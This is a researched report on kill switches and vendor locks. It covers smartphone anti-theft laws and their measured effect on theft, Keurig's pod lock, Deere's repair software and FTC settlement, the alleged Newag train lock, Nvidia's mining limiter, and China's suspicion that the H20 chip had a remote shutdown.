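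In April 2014 CTIA announced a voluntary commitment by major carriers and phone makers, including Apple, Google and Samsung. From July 2015 their new phones would offer a free tool, preloaded or downloadable, for erasing and locking a lost phone and preventing its reactivation. The next month Minnesota passed a law with nearly the same terms. In the joint *Report on Smart Phone Antitheft Functionality*, the industry told the state that its "baseline anti-theft tool" complied with the law.

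Leno's bill in California called for more than a downloadable tool, and the state Senate narrowly rejected it that April. Apple and Microsoft dropped their opposition after he made changes, including a later starting date. The Senate then passed the bill by 26 votes to 8, as the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Smart phones* (2014) recorded. The Assembly passed it in August by 53 to 20, according to the California Senate's *Advanced mobile communications devices* (2014).

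Civil liberties groups worried that the police would use the lock. EFF, which had decoded the printer dots, objected that the bill did not make clear who could activate it, and feared that criminals would use it too. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's transit agency, had already cut mobile service in its stations to head off a protest. California later passed a law restricting such shutdowns, and the kill-switch law applies the same restrictions to phone locks.

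A judge could still approve a shutdown under the clause, and the lock's design probably protects owners more than the clause does. Activation Lock blocks a phone only when someone tries to set it up again, so police could not use it to silence a crowd. Marking phones as lost would lock them at once, but police would need each owner's account or the maker's help. No such shutdown seems to have been reported since, which may be the main reason the objection faded.

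### Whether the lock reduced theft

Smartphone theft was a large part of street crime when the laws passed. *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (Djuhana, 2015) cites Gascón's figure that it made up 60 percent of all robberies in San Francisco. In February 2015, officials from San Francisco, New York and London jointly announced that smartphone theft had fallen sharply since Activation Lock came out in September 2013. London's later figures are less encouraging.

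| City | Offences counted | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone thefts | 12 months from September 2013 | Down 40% | City officials, 2015 |
| New York | iPhone thefts | 12 months from September 2013 | Down 25% | City officials, 2015 |
| London | Smartphone thefts | After September 2013 | Down by half | City officials, 2015 |
| London | Smartphones reported stolen | 2023 to 2024 | 64,000 to about 80,000 | Metropolitan Police |
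| London | Phone thefts and robberies | 2024 to 2025 | 81,439 to 71,867 | Metropolitan Police |
| London | Phone thefts and robberies | January–August, 2025 to 2026 | 49,136 to 39,793 | Metropolitan Police |

The laws cannot have directly caused the early falls, because neither took effect until July 2015, but the campaign for them may have helped. Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, told a House of Commons committee that the company introduced Activation Lock in response to public concern about theft (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

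New York recorded about 14 percent fewer robberies of all kinds in 2014 than in 2013, so some of the drop in iPhone thefts would probably have happened without the kill switch.

A comparison of brands gives better evidence that the lock worked. New York's attorney general reported in June 2014 that robberies of Apple products in New York City had fallen by 19 percent in the first five months of the year, while robberies and thefts of Samsung products had risen by more than 40 percent. Few Samsung phones had a comparable lock then. A general fall in crime should have reduced thefts of both brands. But thieves may have switched from iPhones to Samsung phones, in which case the lock moved some thefts instead of preventing them.

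Dion Price, chief executive of Trustonic, a company that locks phones for operators and lenders, told the committee that California's kill-switch mandate had cut phone theft by about half before the effect faded. He blamed the lack of a central body to run the locks, a service close to what Trustonic sells. He did not separate the effect of the law from that of Apple's earlier lock.

By 2025 more than 90 percent of British iPhone users had Find My turned on, according to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025). Yet phone thefts in London had peaked in 2024. Police said a phone costing £1,000 or more still fetched £300 to £400 on the street. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) gave Apple and Google a sample of about 4,000 IMEIs from stolen phones and concluded from the results that about three-quarters of the phones had gone abroad.

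Thieves had several ways around the lock. Some watched owners type their passcodes before taking the phone, then used the passcodes to change the account settings. Others sold parts, though Price estimated that only 7 to 9 percent of stolen devices ended up in that trade. Apple thought the trade might be significant, and in October 2024 it extended Activation Lock to spare parts, but a part from a locked phone still works with reduced functions. Some thieves used illicit software that could reset a locked iPhone, according to 9to5Mac.

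### What the lock costs owners

Kill switches cause problems mostly in the second-hand market. ecoATM, which buys used phones, warns in *What Is iCloud Activation Lock and How to Check It* that if a seller forgets to sign out, the buyer gets a phone that stops at the setup screen. Apple will not repair, replace or accept as a trade-in a phone that is still locked. A working phone can therefore end up as scrap because its former owner has forgotten a password or can't be found.

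Buyers could once check a phone's Activation Lock status on a public Apple web page. Apple removed the page without explanation, and the check it now recommends requires having the phone in hand, as PhoneArena's *Apple removes iCloud Activation Lock website for reasons unknown* pointed out. The new check doesn't help someone buying online.

Stronger protection can also lock out the rightful owner. In 2024 Apple added Stolen Device Protection, which requires a face or fingerprint scan for sensitive actions. Away from familiar places, critical changes also require a second scan an hour later. Davis told the committee that after his wife dropped her iPhone and broke its face-recognition camera, she had to go home to unlock it. Google has a feature that locks phones when they suddenly go offline, but left it off by default because rural users often lose their signal.

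A lock that needs the owner's password gives thieves a reason to pursue the owner. In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported that criminals were posing as trusted organizations to get victims' passwords, and sometimes threatening victims.

### Britain's dispute over cutting off stolen phones

In October 2023, London's Metropolitan Police asked Apple and Google to use the IMEI of any phone reported stolen to block it from connecting to their online services. Darren Scates, the force's chief technology officer, said the operators' shared block list covered only about 10 percent of the world's networks. Thieves were sending phones to countries the list did not cover.

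The companies had still not agreed when the committee questioned them on June 3, 2025. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, said Google could already cut off a stolen phone, but through the owner's Google account. Its factory reset protection, on by default, requires the previous owner's credentials after a reset. He saw the IMEI as the basis of the operator's relationship with a customer, not of Google's.

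Apple objected because of the risk of fraud. Davis said that more than 1,000 people a month tried to impersonate Apple customers to get their data or delete their accounts, and that these impostors could falsely report a phone stolen. Apple's servers already check the IMEI when a phone activates, so the main difficulty was deciding which theft reports to believe. The police replied that Vodafone had seen no significant abuse of network blocking, and that a company could always reverse a mistaken block.

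Several MPs suspected that the companies profited from theft, since victims buy new phones and people still use paid services on the stolen ones. The Met estimated that replacing London's stolen phones cost about £50 million in 2024. Davis rejected the accusation. Apple's long record of adding locks supports him, although its slowness over the Met's request somewhat weakened his case.

The police proposal would have changed who controls the lock. Only someone with the owner's credentials can use an account lock, but an IMEI is printed on the phone's packaging. Anyone who got a phone's IMEI onto the list could have disabled it, and Scates acknowledged that a coercive partner might try. But the police could also have protected owners who had never turned on a lock or whose lock thieves had bypassed. Neither Price nor Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, expected the change to solve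 phone theft. Zotovic also warned that gangs might respond to lower prices for stolen phones by stealing more of them, unless a stolen phone became completely worthless.

In written evidence that June, Apple said it was considering how to block phones by IMEI. The committee was not satisfied, and in October it urged the Home Secretary to take a firm line. The Independent reported that the MPs doubted the companies' claim that thieves mainly sold phones for parts. The MPs cited a police figure that 78 percent of stolen devices had later reconnected.

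In March 2026 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) called for anti-theft protection to be on by default and threatened to ask for legislation, according to Hello Rayo's *Met team up with Apple and launch special operation* (2026). By June Apple had turned Stolen Device Protection on by default, Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves* reported. Apple also said it had blocked the illicit reset software. The Met's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* announced that the two would share identifiers of stolen phones to see whether the phones reappeared. It did not mention any promise by Apple to refuse service to phones based on their IMEI. The Met still wanted legislation on minimum technical standards.

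Phone theft fell in London, but policing explains at least part of the fall. Thefts had already fallen by 12 percent in 2025, before Apple's changes. In the first five months of 2026 the Met recorded 6,700 fewer phone thefts and robberies than a year earlier, and 4,500 of these were in Westminster, where it had concentrated officers. The fall in the rest of London works out at roughly 10 percent. Apple's changes were worldwide, so they cannot explain why theft fell so much more in Westminster. Vehicle crime, which phone locks do not affect, also fell by 13.9 percent across London in the year to March 2026.

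The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) bases its headline on a comparison between Augusts, but August 2022 had fewer offences (3,311) than August 2026 (3,963). Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said in June that thieves had not managed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in the preceding weeks. If that lasts, it will be better evidence that the locks work than the theft totals are.

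### Benefit and control

Activation lock counts as accepted, but owners are probably less enthusiastic about it than its uptake suggests, because it comes with Find My, which people also want for phones they have mislaid, and Apple's setup screens encourage them to turn it on. Stolen Device Protection, which owners had to enable separately, was on about 55 percent of eligible British devices by mid-2025.

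Ordinary owners seem to care most about the visible benefit, as they did with the IMEI. In the Met's poll of 1,109 British adults in May 2026, 83 percent supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones. Some buyers also accept locks that can be used against them. Trustonic uses the makers' own locking functions on behalf of more than 70 companies in 35 countries, including some that sell phones on credit and can lock them. Price said that one customer in Mexico had reduced the share of financed phones it lost to fraud, theft and missed payments from 35 percent to under 1 percent. Those buyers get a phone they might not otherwise afford, so they may consent largely because they lack alternatives.

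Owner control mattered more to the organized critics. EFF worried mainly about who could trigger the lock, and under California's rules that danger was mostly hypothetical. Nvidia has since made the same distinction, arguing that phone features the user controls are no model for kill switches in chips. Control probably helps explain why no lasting campaign formed against the lock, while the benefit explains why people use it. Their effects are hard to separate because activation lock offers both. A British law that let the police or operators permanently disable phones would be a better test, since owners would keep the benefit but lose some control.

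## Vendor locks in coffee makers, tractors, trains and graphics cards

The activation lock on a phone works against thieves, and the owner can lift it with a password. Manufacturers have also built locks that limit the owner, often to protect their income from supplies or repairs. Keurig, John Deere and Nvidia have sold products with such vendor locks, and security researchers say that the Polish train maker Newag did too. None of the four locks was opt-in, and owners had no switch to turn them off, so control and opt-in can't explain why the cases ended so differently. The cases differed more in how much the makers told buyers and how easily buyers could buy from another maker.

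### Keurig's coffee pods

Keurig's brewers make single cups of coffee from sealed plastic pods called K-Cups. The pods brought in nearly 75 percent of the company's net sales in the first quarter of 2015, according to Geier (2015). Several of Keurig's pod patents expired in 2012, which let other companies sell cheaper pods for its machines. The Keurig 2.0 brewer, released in 2014, checked each pod's lid for a marking found on licensed pods and would not brew a pod without it.

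Keurig told customers that the pod check would let its new machine recognize each pod and brew it properly. BeverageDaily's *Keurig brings back My K-Cup reusable pods* (2015) gave the commercial reason as making people buy only approved pods. The press had covered the plan since early 2014, but some buyers found out only when the machine rejected their favorite brand. The check also ruled out Keurig's own My K-Cup, a refillable pod that took any ground coffee.

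Dissatisfied customers could keep an older Keurig, buy another kind of coffee maker, or follow online videos on getting around the check. Sales of brewers and accessories fell 12 percent in one quarter and 23 percent in the next, which ended on March 28, 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that the results caused the company's shares to fall sharply. Keurig blamed slow sales of the 2.0 and cut its estimates for the year, according to Jed (2015), in *Slow 20 Brewer Sales Deal Keurig A Blow In Second Quarter*. Profit for the quarter fell 4 percent, to $155.5 million. Total revenue still rose 2 percent, probably because people who already had a Keurig went on buying pods. But selling fewer brewers could reduce later pod sales.

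On May 6 Keurig's chief executive, Brian Kelley, told analysts that My K-Cup would return and that the company had "underestimated the passion" people had for it. He also promised to license more outside brands, bringing the total to more than 70, according to a second report by Jed (2015). But Keurig kept the lock, as Fox Business' *What Keurig's New Stance On DRM Means for Unlicensed K-Cups* pointed out. The outcome was "modified" because owners could now brew any coffee if they filled the pod by hand and cleaned it afterwards, but a rival's sealed pod still needed a license.

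Kelley described the people who missed My K-Cup, a refillable pod, as a small share of customers. Techdirt's *Keurig CEO Sort Of (But Not Really) Apologizes* described this as playing down the reaction to the lock as a whole. The sales figures support that view, since a small group could hardly have cut brewer sales by nearly a quarter. Either many more people disliked the lock, or something else about the new model, such as its price, was also putting buyers off. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, but Keurig responded by loosening the restriction.

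### John Deere's repair software

Switching to another make of tractor costs far more than switching to another coffee maker. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), a new large tractor or combine harvester costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can last 20 years or longer. It may contain 20 or more electronic control units, small computers that each run a particular function. When someone replaces one of these units, or certain sensors and valves, a technician has to install software from a Deere server to complete the repair, a step sometimes called parts pairing. Deere's program for this, Service ADVISOR, dates from about 1999, and for most of its history only authorized dealers could get it in the United States.

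Deere therefore restricted repairs by withholding a tool, which in practice worked much like a firmware lock. A farmer could fit the right part and still be unable to finish the repair. This came up often, because technicians worldwide reprogrammed Deere farm machines 1.8 million times in the year to June 2023.

Farmers usually learned about the restriction after something broke. The FTC examined the fault codes of 14 equipment families and identified 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Just 185 of them, about 6 percent, came with a message to contact a dealer. A farmer might pay an independent mechanic and then have to call the dealer anyway. Buyers had even less chance of working out a tractor's lifetime repair costs.

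Deere defended the restriction by citing emissions rules, safety and intellectual property. The FTC called these reasons a pretext and quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". It argued that the real motive was selling parts. One Deere executive said, "If we get the machine in the shop we can control the parts." Dealers fit Deere's own parts almost exclusively, while farmers and independent mechanics often choose cheaper ones.

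The FTC chose these quotations to support its case. In its answer to the court, Deere (2025) acknowledged that dealers and customers got different tools but denied that its practices were unlawful. AgWeb's *FTC Files Right to Repair Lawsuit, John Deere Issues Statement* (2025) reports that the company publicly called the claims "baseless" and pointed to its record of publishing manuals and selling parts directly. The emissions argument looks weak, though, because according to the FTC, Deere's employees acknowledged official guidance that owners should get the same emissions repair tools as dealers.

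Farmers who objected had few good options. Deere sold more large tractors and combines in the United States than its two largest competitors together. Switching brands meant buying new machines, learning to operate them and perhaps losing years of farm data. Independent companies such as Bosch sold diagnostic tools, but these could not reprogram Deere's control units. Some farmers hacked their own machines.

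From 2017 Deere also offered Customer Service ADVISOR, a reduced version of its program that could not reprogram control units either. By 2025 it cost $3,160 for the first year. A Deere employee had predicted that nearly all customers would find the price prohibitive, adding, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

### Deere's 2023 agreement and the lawsuits

On January 8, 2023, Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organization. According to Harrington's *American Farm Bureau and John Deere Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, Deere promised farmers and independent mechanics timely access to manuals, software and special tools on "fair and reasonable" terms, which could include a fee. It did not have to reveal trade secrets or help anyone override emission controls, safety features or power limits.

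In return, the Farm Bureau agreed to encourage its member organizations not to support right-to-repair laws, which would require manufacturers to share repair tools. If such a law passed, either side could leave the memorandum with 15 days' notice. A court was unlikely to enforce the memorandum because it was not a binding contract.

The agreement barely changed which repairs farmers could do. According to the FTC, Deere maintained that it only had to supply the reduced program, and cited the agreement when it lobbied against state laws. Colorado passed a repair law in 2023 anyway, but the FTC said that Deere still offered the same there as in other states. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* found that tools under such agreements were often missing, inferior to the dealers' versions or unreasonably expensive.

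The FTC sued Deere on January 15, 2025, accusing it of monopolizing repairs that required the full program. Five states took part in the case. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, voted against suing because settlement talks were under way. He had become chairman by the time the FTC settled the case on July 8, 2026. He argued in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that farmers were getting relief without waiting for further litigation. Lipton (2026) reports in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that some observers still asked why the administration had not gone to trial.

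The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out what Deere must do for ten years:

- Give owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those that dealers have, including reprogramming and the ability to reset electronic locks.
- Let them restart a machine that has shut down because of an emissions fault, once they have repaired it.
- Set fair prices, taking into account what farmers and mechanics can afford.
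- Share any new repair tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it.
- Tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

The rule on prices addresses the problem the employee had described, and the order is enforceable, unlike the 2023 agreement. An unnamed company that makes engines for a few Deere models must give approval before Deere can release some functions for them. Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

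Deere had started to change before the settlement. In 2025 it launched PRO Service, a program that lets owners reprogram parts and uses a machine's serial number to find the right information. Deere was already facing the FTC's case and a class action from 2022, so it was probably responding at least partly to legal pressure. In April 2026 it agreed to pay $99 million to settle the class action. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that this would return 26 to 53 percent of what farmers had overpaid since January 2018. The settlement was still a proposal in September, when the campaign group Farm Action published advice for farmers in *John Deere Settlement* (2026).

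The FTC's order takes legal force when the judge signs it, but Deere agreed to follow it in the meantime. The main outstanding functions, such as reprogramming without an internet connection, are due by December 31, 2026. Deere said PRO Service had about a thousand daily users after a year, very few for some 1.8 million machines. Farmers don't need a repair program every day, so the low number doesn't show that they have little use for it. Wired's reporter, whom Tsai also quotes, thought many customers had not heard of the program.

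The outcome is "modified". Deere still writes the software and charges for access, so it keeps some control over repairs. But it may require an independent mechanic to get the owner's consent before using the tools on a machine, which gives the owner a say they didn't have when only dealers had access.

### Newag's trains

Deere acknowledged that dealers had a better tool, but Newag denies that it locked its trains. The dispute concerns Newag's Impuls electric trains. In 2022, Koleje Dolnośląskie (Lower Silesian Railways), a regional operator in southwestern Poland, was sending these trains to SPS, an independent workshop, for major maintenance.

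According to RailTarget, two trains would not start after SPS had worked on them. SPS brought in a working train to tow one of them away, but when it coupled the two together, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls failed in very similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin, on the other side of the country. With more than half of the trains out of service, the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but no such system appeared in the 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS owed a penalty for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

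The researchers extracted and studied the software from the trains' controllers. The trains in Lower Silesia returned to service in August 2022, and in December 2023 the researchers announced that the software contained undocumented conditions for preventing a train from starting. These included the replacement of a component. In some trains the software compared the GPS position with the coordinates of particular workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and locked a train that had stayed at one of them for some time. Some proposals for AI chips would also restrict a product based on its location. The researchers found an undocumented sequence of controls in the driver's cab that released the lock.

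Newag rejected the findings as slander and part of an illegal publicity campaign by competitors, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. The company suggested that outsiders had interfered with the trains, and wanted the ones the researchers had worked on taken out of service for safety reasons.

Dragon Sector replied that all the trains were still running the original software and that nobody could update it remotely, according to Railway Technology. If so, anyone who planted the code would have needed physical access to each train. Newag weakened its safety argument by stating in a later copyright suit that the researchers had installed no modified software.

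SPS paid the researchers and had an obvious interest in blaming Newag. But the evidence is computer code in trains that belong to other companies, so investigators can check it. Trains also failed in more than one region, which supports the researchers' account. According to Railway Supply, some trains in West Pomerania broke down before anyone had sent them for repair, which makes it harder to blame SPS. A stay at a rival's workshop cannot explain those failures, although one of the other conditions might. The researchers' account of what the software did seems more convincing than Newag's, but the code alone does not prove who ordered it or why.

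Dragon Sector doubted that Newag would go to court, but it did. Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that the company sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million. SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors also took up the case.

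Newag's copyright claim is that the researchers copied and decompiled its software without a license. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors. Newag could argue that decompiling a program to publish its contents goes beyond correcting errors. The researchers could reply that a train that won't start after maintenance has the kind of fault the ruling covers. The dispute was still unresolved in March 2025 (RailwayNews, *Hacked Polish Trains*, 2025).

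The outcome is hard to classify while Newag denies that the feature was its own. The researchers unlocked the trains but left the original software, including the lock code, in place. Polish operators have continued to buy from Newag. Railway Gazette's *Newag news* lists a firm order for seven more trains from another regional operator, Koleje Małopolskie, in January 2026. RailwayNews' *PKP Intercity Orders 35 Hybrid Units for €798M Poland* (2026) reports that the national long-distance company, PKP Intercity, has a €798 million contract with Newag for 35 trains.

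Operators may have doubted the accusations, or thought that Newag would not dare to do it again. They may also have had little choice, since few companies build trains for the Polish market and a public buyer could not easily reject a bidder over accusations that no court had confirmed.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia, by contrast, announced its lock a week before the product went on sale. In early 2021 gamers were competing for its graphics cards with people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned coins by using computers to solve numerical puzzles before other miners did. Graphics cards were good at this, and a card's hash rate was the number of guesses it could make per second.

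Nvidia announced on February 18, 2021, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), that the drivers for its new RTX 3060, the software through which a computer runs the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia said it wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners so that gamers could get them. It also introduced a separate line for miners, the CMP (Cryptocurrency Mining Processor), which could not display graphics.

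Cards that people already owned kept their full speed, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of the more expensive RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, and put "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on their boxes. Shoppers could see which cards had the limiter, whereas Deere tractors had no such label.

Nvidia had said that users could not remove the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another. In mid-March, a driver that Nvidia released for developers accidentally included internal code that lifted the limit in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the limit. Miners also circumvented the limiter, TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's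 RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported.

In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and threatened to publish more of it unless the company removed the limiter. Nvidia kept the limiter in place. On September 15, Ethereum switched to a system that did not use mining, and a new driver removed the limiter in October. The outcome is "withdrawn", although Nvidia gave up the lock because it no longer served a purpose, not because of objections.

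Many gamers seem to have welcomed the limiter. One post on TechPowerUp introduced Nvidia's press release with "finally!" The main reason was probably the shortage of Nvidia's newest cards, which had been extremely difficult to buy since their launch in late 2020 because of low production, resellers' bots and bulk purchases by miners. The limiter did not slow games, so most gamers lost nothing they wanted and might have found it easier to buy a card. It did hurt gamers who mined when they weren't playing, and it probably lowered the price miners would pay for a used card.

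Nvidia also had a commercial reason to separate the two groups of customers. A miner can sell a used gaming card to a gamer, who then does not buy a new one, but a card that can't display graphics has little value to gamers. The new mining cards were not obviously better for miners. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the figures:

| Card | Type | Million guesses per second | Power (watts) |
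|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | Gaming, no limiter | 98 | 224 |
| 90HX | Mining | 86 | 320 |
| 30HX | Mining | 26 | 125 |

The RTX 3080 mined over 60 percent more per watt than the 90HX, the fastest of the mining cards. AnandTech concluded that the mining cards would make financial sense only if they were very cheap. TechRadar gave the RTX 3060's normal speed as 40 to 45 million guesses per second. Half of that is 20 to 23 million, slightly below the speed of the slowest mining card, the 30HX. This may be a coincidence, but it gave miners choosing between the two some reason to buy the 30HX.

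It is unclear whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. Cards stayed scarce and expensive for the rest of 2021, but the shortage might have been worse without the limiter. Gamers may have supported it mainly because it targeted people they blamed for the shortage.

### Who was harmed and who could leave

| Lock | Who bore the cost | What they could buy instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keurig | Owners who wanted other coffee | Many other coffee makers | Modified in 2015 |
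| Deere | Farmers and independent mechanics | Another make, at very high cost | Modified in 2025 and 2026 |
| Newag | Operators, passengers and rival workshops | Other makers' trains, when next ordering | In dispute |
| Nvidia | Miners | Older cards, rivals' cards or mining cards | Withdrawn in 2022 |

Keurig's customers could switch to another machine cheaply, and the company gave way within about a year of the launch. Each person who switched reduced Keurig's sales, so customers did not need a regulator or an organized campaign. Farmers had a much more serious grievance but got slower results. Nine years passed between Deere's first reduced repair tool and the order to provide an equivalent one, which farmers won only after state lobbying campaigns, a class action and a federal lawsuit. Buyers without alternatives can force a change only if they have another way to put pressure on the maker,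 such as the courts.

In 2021 Nvidia had little to fear from losing customers, because it was selling every gaming card it could make and wanted miners to buy something else. The customers it most wanted to keep had no reason to object to the limiter. Keurig's lock also protected a profitable product line, but it inconvenienced the households that Keurig needed as customers. This suggests that the number of people a lock harms matters less than whether they are the customers the maker most wants to keep.

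Newag's case is different because the buyers did not know about the lock. The documentation did not mention the code, so they could not refuse to buy the trains over it or bargain for its removal. Operators found out only after passengers had lost services, and the workshop that had to explain the failures had not chosen the trains.

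## China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 chip

In July 2025, China's internet regulator raised the suspicion that Nvidia's H20 AI chip had tracking and remote shutdown built in. It offered no evidence comparable to the software Dragon Sector extracted from Newag's trains and analyzed, and the features may not exist. The case was also unusual because the objection came from a government, which can stop its own companies from buying a product whether or not they share its worries.

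### From the export ban to the summons

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit within those limits. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then, Chinese companies that relied on the chip had seen the US government cut off the supply without needing a kill switch.

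On July 31, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks". The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). It did not name the experts. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), it asked the company for supporting material.

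The lawmakers' proposal concerned functions they wanted in future exports. If the H20 had already been reporting its location, Congress would have had less reason to consider a bill on location checks. The experts' claim would be much stronger evidence if anyone could examine it. The experts may have been describing what a chip could support rather than what it does. An AI chip has an identifier and runs firmware that its maker writes, so the maker could use them to build a location check or a remote lock. Nvidia later developed optional tracking software for its customers. "Mature" may therefore be a fair description of the components, but that is not evidence that anyone had combined them in the H20.

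### Trackers in the shipments

On August 13 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the tactic, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The two sources said the tactic applied only to selected shipments under investigation (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, which came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips (Crouse, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, 2025). American police have used trackers against smugglers for decades, but using them on chips was fairly new (Fortune, 2025).

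Investigators added the trackers to particular shipments. The trackers were not built into the chips, and a buyer who found one could throw it away. The report did not confirm the regulator's suspicion, and it appeared too late to have prompted the summons.

The devices that American officials hid in shipments may count slightly against the suspicion that Nvidia's chips can reveal their location, since investigators who could locate the chips that way would have had little reason to hide devices in the boxes. This is weak evidence, because an intelligence agency might not share such an ability with the people who chase smugglers. The hidden devices probably reduced trust anyway, because Chinese customers now had a good reason to check new servers for something American officials had hidden in them.

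### What Nvidia's denial could establish

Nvidia denied the charge at once. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In August the company published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It makes four main claims, some of which a buyer could check more easily than others.

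| Nvidia's claim | Kind of claim | How a buyer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware | Assurance | Tests could find one but could not rule one out |
| They never will | Promise | No check is possible, and a US law could override it |
| Built-in backdoors harm security, as Clipper showed | Argument from history | Read the public record, which does not concern the H20 |
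| Its monitoring software works with the user's knowledge and consent | Statement about current products | Leave the software out and watch what the machine sends |

Clipper, which hardly anyone outside the US government bought, is a reasonable example of what happens when buyers distrust an access function, but Nvidia described it loosely. It wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, whereas the flaw Blaze found would have let users escape government access. The bigger problem is that the regulator was asking whether Nvidia had a backdoor. Clipper shows only why a company should not want one, and a company might build one anyway if its government insisted.

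In the statement, Nvidia also distinguished optional software, which the user controls, from a kill switch fixed in hardware, which it called "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is close to the distinction between owner control and third-party control, but not identical, because outsiders can control software as well as hardware. Nvidia's mining limiter, which worked partly through the driver, was public and could not shut down a chosen card remotely, so it was not a kill switch. But it did show that Nvidia could sell a product with a restriction that the company controlled and the owner did not. Nvidia did not discuss who can issue new firmware for the H20 or whether the owner can refuse it, both of which a cautious buyer would want to know.

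A buyer with enough money could test the assurance in several ways:

- Run the chips on an isolated network and record everything that they and their software try to send. This should catch a chip that reports its location over the network, and a machine with no outside connection cannot receive a shutdown command.
- Take the driver and firmware apart, as Dragon Sector did with the trains, or ask Nvidia to let inspectors read the source code.
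- Open sample chips and photograph the circuits. A chip like this has tens of billions of transistors, so the inspectors would probably need Nvidia's design files to make sense of the pictures.

Finding a backdoor in any of these tests would settle the dispute, but finding nothing would prove much less, because a hidden function could stay inactive until triggered in a way the testers did not know, and a later firmware update could add a new backdoor. Nvidia endorsed the principle of "independent validation" but named no laboratory that had examined the H20. An outside examination would have been more persuasive than anything in the statement, but it would have been difficult to arrange. Nvidia would have been reluctant to give its designs to a Chinese state laboratory, and US export rules might not have allowed it.

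The best reason to believe Nvidia is its commercial interest. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that a confirmed backdoor would be a huge blow to the company's business worldwide. They meant this as a warning, but it also gives Nvidia a strong motive not to build one. It seems more likely than not that the H20 had no working kill switch, though this judgment is based on incentives and the absence of public evidence, and no inspection supports it.

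### What Chinese buyers did next

China's government did not wait for proof before urging firms to avoid the H20. The Hoover Institution's news digest carried the headline *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban* in August 2025. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that Nvidia and AMD had Washington's permission to sell but got a cool welcome in China, where they had to reassure officials that their chips posed no security risk.

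The argument then moved to a better chip. After a summit with Xi Jinping later in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful processor that Nvidia had not cut down for China. In January 2026 the US began to review applications individually, subject to security conditions. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). With American permission in place, Beijing became the main obstacle:

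- In early July 2026 it was considering letting companies buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested, Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*.
- In mid-July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.
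- In August the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent under individual import licenses. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
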